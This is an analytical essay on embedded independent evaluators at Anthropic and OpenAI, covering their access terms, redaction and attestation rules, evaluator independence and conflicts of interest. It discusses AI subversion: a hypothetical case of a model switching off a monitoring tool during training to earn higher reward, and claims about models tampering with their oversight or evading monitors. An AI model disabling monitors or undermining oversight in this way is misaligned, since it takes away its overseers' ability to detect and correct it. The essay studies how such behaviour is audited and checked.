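Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

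Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will assess models' alignment, test safeguards and attack models to find weaknesses. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

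OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | People and time | What they can see | Who sets the questions | Who may redact | What the public gets |
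|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk team does | METR, which controls its methods and conclusions | Anthropic, but it can't veto conclusions | METR's risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff | Four claims, written by Apollo and agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
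| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved staff for six weeks, from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Agreed in advance; Transluce can ask for more | OpenAI | One report, covering only released models |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR, within the run | OpenAI | METR's findings |
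| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Models' internals during training | Chiefly OpenAI's needs in monitoring and debugging | OpenAI | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In a separate project, METR assesses how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

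Goodfire fits least well with the others because the main readers of its work are OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust what OpenAI tells them.

### How OpenAI's protocols work

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for scoping, on-site work, disputes, employee discussions, attestation and publication, along with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce and Apollo Research have published terms that show what most of these mean for the evaluators.

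OpenAI and the evaluator first agree on a question and on the materials for answering it. The evaluator can ask for more materials during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to provide them. These later requests matter because an investigator rarely knows at the start which records will be important. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits the team to publishing what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. METR has more freedom within its one training run, where it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns.

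Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI pays for the computing power, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI must approve each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on the models, so it doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's.

If Transluce disagrees with a refusal or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This process is a real check on middle managers, but none of its steps takes the dispute outside OpenAI and its foundation.

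Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else at the company contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. But an employee can't quietly report a problem to the evaluators if OpenAI has to hear about the conversation first.

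Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They say the handling of their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure what they may share with outside experts. They have an obvious grievance, but they also know how collaboration with outside experts worked in practice. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

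Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In METR's GPT-5 evaluation, attestations covered matters that METR couldn't inspect, whereas Apollo also needs them to publish some facts it has already heard. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But OpenAI can also keep an embarrassing remark out of the report by declining to attest to it, if no document supports it.

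OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee gets the complete version. OpenAI's protocol also provides for responsible disclosure periods, like those in security research.

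Apollo Research's agreement now rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Its terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated whatever they learned from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

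However, Transluce's pilot keeps some of the old secrecy. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Risks from internal models are one of the main reasons to have embedded evaluators, so this restriction keeps some of the most valuable findings from the public.

### One finding under different terms

In a hypothetical case, Apollo Research's team samples 10,000 transcripts from a training run and finds 200 in which the model switched off a monitoring tool, finished its task faster and received a higher reward. In an approved interview, an engineer tells the team that staff had noticed this behavior two months earlier and carried on to meet a deadline. The public report would depend on what OpenAI did next.

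| OpenAI's response | What the report could tell the public |
|---|---|
| It redacts nothing and attests to the engineer's account | Training rewarded the model for disabling a monitor in 2% of sampled transcripts, and staff knew about it for two months |
| It attests, but redacts the figures and the description of the task | Training sometimes rewarded subversion, and staff knew for two months. OpenAI removed evidence that readers would need to judge how common it was |
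| It redacts nothing, but declines to attest, and the team finds no other proof | The 2% figure, and a note that OpenAI declined an attestation, so Apollo can't reach a conclusion about how the company responded |
| It declines to attest, but the team finds a dated record of the decision | The 2% figure and the two-month delay, unless OpenAI redacts the record as confidential |

Redaction leaves the finding about training in place but hides its scale, so a reader can't tell whether the figure is 2% or 60%. A refused attestation can remove a finding altogether. The loss is greatest for claims about the company's conduct, because testing a model can't reveal what the staff knew.

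The notes in the second and third rows are possible because Apollo Research secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Each of Apollo Research's reports will list the questions the team couldn't assess. The team is also allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and to report if OpenAI declines an attestation.

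When evaluators report that a company refused to confirm something, readers will wonder why, which makes refusing less attractive to the company. Readers still won't know whether the missing fact was damaging or just a trade secret, but they can lower their confidence in the conclusions that depend on it. They couldn't do that if the report left the subject out.

Apollo Research publicly criticized the pilot within three weeks of announcing it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said such limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

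### Testing a developer's claims one at a time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. Without a clear question, an embedded team with broad access could spend months reading documents and end with only a vague impression of the company. The paper borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries and focuses on the risk that scheming models escape human control. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

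The method depends heavily on who writes the claims, because a developer that wrote its own could choose ones that are easy to defend. At OpenAI, the four claims came from the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set them out on October 1, six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors.

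| Apollo's claim in October | OpenAI's version in November | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The same | A training task that rewards the model for evading a monitor |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion | An earlier checkpoint that tampers with its own oversight |
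| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | The same | One confirmed attempt in the records of internal use |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Subversive reasoning would be detectable | Known examples that the monitors miss |

The second and fourth claims became weaker between October and November. A model may have a propensity that the tests don't elicit, and reasoning can be detectable in principle even if nobody is looking for it. Apollo Research uses similar wording in its announcement, so this may just be shorthand. Even so, a reader should want the October versions tested.

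The claims about training and internal deployment are the easiest to refute and the hardest to confirm, because a single clear counterexample is enough. Suppose that one training transcript in 10,000 rewards subversion, and the evaluators read 5,000 transcripts chosen at random. The chance that they see no example is:

(1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.61

Evaluators reading transcripts by hand would probably miss the problem, even though a large run might contain thousands of transcripts that show it, so they can't confirm the claim this way. Apollo Research suggests having language models scan the training data for warning signs, using instructions that the evaluators write. The evaluators would still need some raw examples to find out what the scan misses.

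The fourth claim also requires a history of what the developer did during training. Suppose its staff notice alarming passages in the model's reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. This may be sensible, but after enough rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from teaching the model to hide such thoughts. Evaluators can't tell from the final model how often this happened, so they need a log of what staff observed and how they responded. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the records of its training interventions, which may be among the most useful parts of the pilot.

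### Protecting what evaluators learn

Evaluators who work inside a developer may see some of its most valuable secrets. Apollo Research divides these secrets into two kinds. Some, such as training data or millions of reasoning transcripts, are worth stealing only in bulk. A developer can protect them by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data can leave. Others, such as a new training method, fit into a few sentences. No technical control can make an evaluator forget them, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

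In July, Apollo Research proposed building trust with small pilots. A developer might share an old training run, or only the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently. By that standard, OpenAI's narrow scope is a reasonable start, and Apollo's later complaint seems a little harsh. But Apollo made that proposal before Altman promised employee-like access. Studying one part of one model's training also can't show that training as a whole didn't reward subversion.

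Evaluators can assess a training run while it is under way, so their work need not delay a release. Pre-release tests can't start until the model is nearly finished, so time spent on them can delay the launch. An embedded team may therefore get more time with less burden on the developer, once the company has accepted the risk of letting it in.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

The OpenAI assessments had produced no published findings by early December 2026. The closest thing to a first result is METR's November assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. It is only partly a product of embedding, because METR's access for the study ran from August 12 to October 29, and Anthropic didn't announce the new arrangement until two months after that access began.

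Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic provided data and interviews that exceeded METR's expectations, although the company could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

METR's access allowed it to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

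Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin that the company itself didn't believe in. Neither testing a released model nor carefully reading the public report could have exposed this.

METR's estimate that the pace doubled is uncertain and applies to well-specified tasks. The METR team was not unanimous about it. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

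Access to staff helped METR interpret these numbers. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The staff's answers may still be consistent with the modest overall speed-up, because a company that writes code 12 times faster can still have to wait for its training runs.

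METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's own staff had reached no consensus on this question. METR writes that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more troubling, because readers have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting evidence they can't see, as well as its honesty.

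### Whether the access matches the promise

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly object that it falls short of what Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read staff conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

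Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible. But he agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate agreement with the US government, and doesn't mention what Altman promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, says evaluators are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

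Starting small is sensible when four outside groups arrive at once. But the lack of standards doesn't excuse OpenAI for offering less than it pledged, because Anthropic acknowledged the same lack and still gave METR much wider access a month later. On any ordinary reading, people who need permission to talk to colleagues and can't see the company's messages don't have employee-like access. OpenAI would have done better to call this a limited pilot and say when it meant to keep Altman's promise.

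A company that can redact evidence from a report keeps a good deal of power over it, even without a veto. METR conceded that Anthropic's redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". That concession supports Chiodo's view that a company shouldn't reserve any right to redact.

Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access so they can publish reasoned conclusions from evidence it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to release. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

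McCandlish's argument has merit. If AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, publishing methods for speeding it up would make the problem worse. But a company trying to protect a commercial lead would make the same argument. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust one more group with its secrets, but readers would no longer depend on a single evaluator's interpretation.

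## What makes an evaluator independent

A second evaluator could settle doubts about METR's interpretation only if it owed Anthropic nothing that might soften its own. Companies describe nearly every outside evaluator as independent, but an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still need its goodwill to keep working. Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Six questions turn this into something a reader can check:

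1. Who chose the evaluator, and who decided what it would examine?
2. Who pays for the work, including computing power and free use of models?
3. Do the evaluator or its staff own part of the developer, or sell it anything else?
4. Where did the staff work before, and where might they work next?
5. Who can end the arrangement, and on what grounds?
6. Can the evaluator publish findings that the developer dislikes?

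American law settles several of these questions for the auditors of listed companies. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from executives and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It also bars audit firms from selling services such as bookkeeping to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. The client still pays the auditor. AI evaluators have mostly had to negotiate their own terms.

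### Four evaluators compared

The table applies the questions to three specialist evaluators and one large commercial firm. Staff ties need more explanation than a table allows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff | Anthropic |
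| Who pays | No fee from Anthropic, which provides free use of its models | OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, which some decline | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Anthropic |
| Other dealings | Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 | Joint research with OpenAI; Apollo also has a monitoring product | Transluce makes software for analysing AI agents | Reportedly a customer and deployment partner |
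| How long it lasts | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 | Both companies expect to invest over five years |
| Bad news | METR has published disagreements | OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls its text but can't report on internal-only models | Anthropic has said its evaluators may publish unfavourable findings |

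Developers chose every evaluator in the table, and they also influence the questions evaluators ask. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One is that the company should get time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI can't list weak points it has overlooked, although it may know better than anyone where the others are.

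METR takes no fee from Anthropic. For its study of the pace of research, it accepted free tokens and used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also attaches notes on independence to its work. In the note on its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says that it worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off on the final version. The disclosure is candid, but the arrangement is fairly weak because readers of the system card can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

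OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This policy rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

Apollo Research may end up judging methods it has helped to examine, which accountants call a self-review threat. It has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's training against scheming, and in its new pilot it is testing whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their alignment. Apollo also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, which could instead bias it toward being too harsh, because it benefits if customers think developers' own monitors miss things.

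Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But OpenAI screens the team for conflicts of interest, which protects OpenAI from evaluators with a stake in a rival. The public should worry more about evaluators who are too friendly with OpenAI.

Disputes over Transluce's access can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee's membership matters more than the full board's, but this overlap makes it harder to treat the committee as independent of the company.

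Accenture has the clearest financial conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it is paying the firm and said that pooled or government funding would be better. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, by an anonymous commentator (claudenews, 2026), adds that Accenture already uses Claude and helps other companies deploy it. If so, good news about Claude's safety would benefit Accenture's business with Anthropic.

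Accenture's size offers its independence some protection. If the whole $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be roughly 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The firm could afford to lose the contract, but the managers who run the contract might feel differently, since their jobs and bonuses could depend on this one client.

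Conflicts of interest can arise from sources other than evaluation fees. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns that private companies that both curate data and evaluate models, such as Scale AI, may be biased even when they act in good faith. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's embedded assessors, reportedly turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Staff who own shares in an evaluator have a strong reason to please a potential buyer. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but readers should know about a takeover approach before they read the assessment.

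### Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods

OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. In a conflict disclosure, evaluators list the investments, past jobs, relationships and other interests that could affect their judgement. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it assesses. Without one, someone at an evaluator might be too lenient with a company that could soon hire them.

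If evaluators disclose conflicts of interest only to the developer, the public can't judge those conflicts. A cooling-off period should cover moves from developer to evaluator as well as the reverse, because a former employee may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues or a system they helped build. For comparison, American law makes an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from the firm's audit team.

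Long waiting periods before evaluators can join AI developers are a problem in a field this small. If METR's staff couldn't join any developer for two years after an assessment, some good researchers would refuse to do assessments. A narrower rule could bar them for just one year, and only from the company they had assessed.

Another option is recusal, where a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a particular decision. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR later separated, and went on to lead AI safety work at CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while remaining a government adviser, and he will recuse himself from government work on OpenAI. Recusal works well when a large organisation can give the task to somebody else, but an evaluator with a handful of specialists may have nobody else to give it to.

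### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditor pay comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire certified private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement with 473 plants.

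The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, which are known as back-checks.
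- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checkers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The figure was 59% in the researchers' own measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to better auditors.

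The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Truthful reports gave them a reason to clean up, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties.

The experiment is unusually strong evidence because random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner plants chose stricter auditors. But it can't show how much each change contributed, so central payment without back-checks might have achieved much less.

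### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

AI evaluators who refuse fees don't face quite the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, but they still depend on developers for access. METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Access can therefore influence an evaluator much as a fee does, because losing it would prevent the evaluator from doing its most important work. Paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't remove this dependence, so the reform would also need someone other than the developer to guarantee access.

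Random assignment is difficult with so few qualified evaluators. A lottery could assign a biosecurity group to assess training incentives, or one organisation to cover three developers at once. It could still work within a single field, with a draw for each assessment, if at least two or three evaluators were competent in that field.

Back-checks carry over best to tests with clear results. A second team could rerun a sample of the hacking exercises on the same checkpoint and compare the scores. An opinion about whether a company's safeguards are adequate is much harder to check this way, because two competent, honest evaluators could disagree.

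Back-checks also deter less when there are few reports. Suppose somebody rechecks one result in five at random. A pollution auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

If an AI evaluator publishes three long reports a year and softens one, there is only a 20% chance that somebody rechecks the softened report. With so few reports, a second evaluator should probably recheck the main finding of each.

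The experiment supports paying auditors differently, but its effect on pollution also depended on Gujarat having a regulator that could punish polluters. If an AI evaluator truthfully reports a serious problem and nobody can act on it, the developer may carry on as before.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. The article responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges raises four objections, some of which deserve more weight than others.

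METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Accountants must avoid the appearance of a conflict as well as actual bias, and METR's ties plainly create that appearance. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be worth doing.

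Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It has about 35 staff, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. This is a good objection to treating METR as a supervisor of the whole company, but a weaker one to having it study a single question. METR's investigation of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews, and still exposed the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates.

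The third objection is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges points out are those companies' main product. METR is also indirectly connected to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded ARC while METR was still part of ARC. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded.

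Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. A grant that passes through another institution is weak evidence of influence over METR's findings. The tokens are a more direct benefit, but METR can't honestly resell them and an evaluator needs some way to run models, so they are more like equipment on loan from a laboratory than a salary.

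The final objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Gyges ranks it last, but it weakens the comparison with banks the most. A bank can't remove its government supervisor, and the supervisor has legal powers to back up a complaint. METR can tell the public about a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it, and that would be true even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic.

METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, including doubts about the early-warning threshold, and has disclosed how heavily Anthropic redacted its evidence. This makes it unlikely that METR simply favours the company. But METR has so far accepted Anthropic's overall risk ratings, as it would if the ratings were right, or if it were willing to criticise anything except those ratings.

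Gyges is right that METR isn't a substitute for a regulator, but goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a malicious lie, because Amodei may just have overstated what a voluntary arrangement can do.

### Cultural capture and the need for closeness

An evaluator can also lose its independence gradually, without any money changing hands. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for Friday drinks with the staff, and find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Embedded auditors may come to share the company's assumptions about which risks matter and which shortcuts are normal. They may not realise this has happened, so a conflict disclosure won't reveal it.

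Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. An evaluator who follows this advice will spend a lot of time with the company's staff. Many people with the right expertise will also have worked at a developer or know somebody who does.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives an early example of how an evaluator's separation from the developer can make a test less effective. ARC was testing Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves. Anthropic expected the work to be straightforward but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help. ARC kept some details of its approach from the company, as auditors usually do to protect a test. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC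 find more concerning behaviour if it had known those details earlier.

The people who trained a model often know best how to draw out its abilities, so an evaluator who keeps too much distance from the developer may miss a danger that the developer could have helped to find. This is a sound technical reason for evaluators to work closely with developers, even though developers have an obvious interest in recommending it.

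METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report shows how working closely with a developer can improve the report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed some of the problems, and METR added some new ones to its list. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing behind Claude Opus 4, though it kept the estimate private. But readers of the final review can't see all the earlier criticisms, so they have to trust METR that Anthropic resolved them rather than just persuading METR to drop them.

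An evaluator can limit this risk by having some staff gather evidence inside the company while colleagues who have never worked there decide what it shows. The second group would need access to the confidential evidence, but wouldn't have to work alongside the people they were criticising. Publishing the list of issues from each draft, with a brief note on how the company resolved each one, would also help.

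### When employees talk to evaluators

Much of the benefit of closeness comes from what employees tell evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. OpenAI said an investigation confirmed they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A spokesperson said they had broken the trust essential to the company's work.

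In their open letter, the researchers stress the fear and confusion among the colleagues they left behind. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and has worked at a frontier developer, so he knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and the rule may have been too unclear for staff who worked with evaluators every day. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what information was involved, whether METR's agreement with OpenAI covered it, and what OpenAI had told its staff about sharing it.

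OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, which covers how employees report misconduct, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as an example of misconduct. A company needs a rule like this to keep its secrets from competitors. But an evaluator is also a third party, and an employee who is unsure whether a particular answer is authorised is safest saying nothing.

Evaluators also have limited legal protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't cover outside evaluators.

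Evaluators can at least ask about the problem, as METR did in its 2025 review when it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the evidence behind it. A "no" is only weak reassurance, because frightened employees may not have told the company either. A better agreement would list the subjects that staff may discuss without permission, promise not to punish honest mistakes, and let employees approach evaluators without the company learning who they are. OpenAI, for example, could still forbid people to reveal its training methods while allowing them to say that a safety test had been skipped.

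### Comparing the remedies

No single reform deals with all six questions.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The evaluator's income no longer comes from one developer | The developer can still choose, restrict or remove the evaluator |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer can't shop for a lenient evaluator or dismiss a critical one | The regulator may lack expertise or come under political pressure |
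| Rotation | Friendships and shared assumptions have less time to form | Each new team has to learn the company's systems again |
| Accreditation | Readers know the evaluator meets a minimum standard of competence | A competent evaluator can still depend on the client |
| Disclosure | Readers can take conflicts into account | The conflicts remain |

Pooled funding looks feasible because developers are already prepared to spend a lot. Anthropic's $200 million a year would pay for dozens of audits even at several million dollars each, so the supply of qualified people will probably be a tighter limit than money. The fund would need a board that developers don't control, because otherwise they would still be choosing their evaluators indirectly.

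Having a regulator assign evaluators is the most complete way to keep developers from controlling who evaluates them, but it requires legal powers and enough competent evaluators to choose from. Until those exist, a developer could sign a fixed-term contract with an evaluator and agree to publish its reasons if it ends the work early, which would make a dismissal public but not prevent it.

Rotating evaluators can mean losing someone who has spent months learning how a company trains and monitors its models. Financial auditing has a reasonable compromise, in which the lead partner changes but the firm can stay. METR could likewise change the person responsible for its conclusions about Anthropic every year or two while keeping some of the team.

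Accreditation helps exclude incompetent evaluators, whether it comes from a professional body or a state register. But Gujarat's auditors were certified when they submitted false readings, so accreditation can't be the main protection against a conflict of interest.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, since an evaluator can publish its funding, staff ties and contract terms without waiting for a regulator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence about risk should also be public, because a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She writes in a personal capacity, but her employer, METR, is one of the organisations whose judgement the public currently has to trust. METR's ties matter less when other researchers can check more of the evidence.

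## Certificates and bias audits for organisations that use AI

Most organisations that use AI can't investigate a developer as METR does, so they choose products based partly on documents from the vendor. Suppose a retailer wants to buy an AI agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The vendor, which built the agent on another company's model, sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Even if all three are genuine, the retailer may still not know how often the agent refunds the wrong person.

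### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

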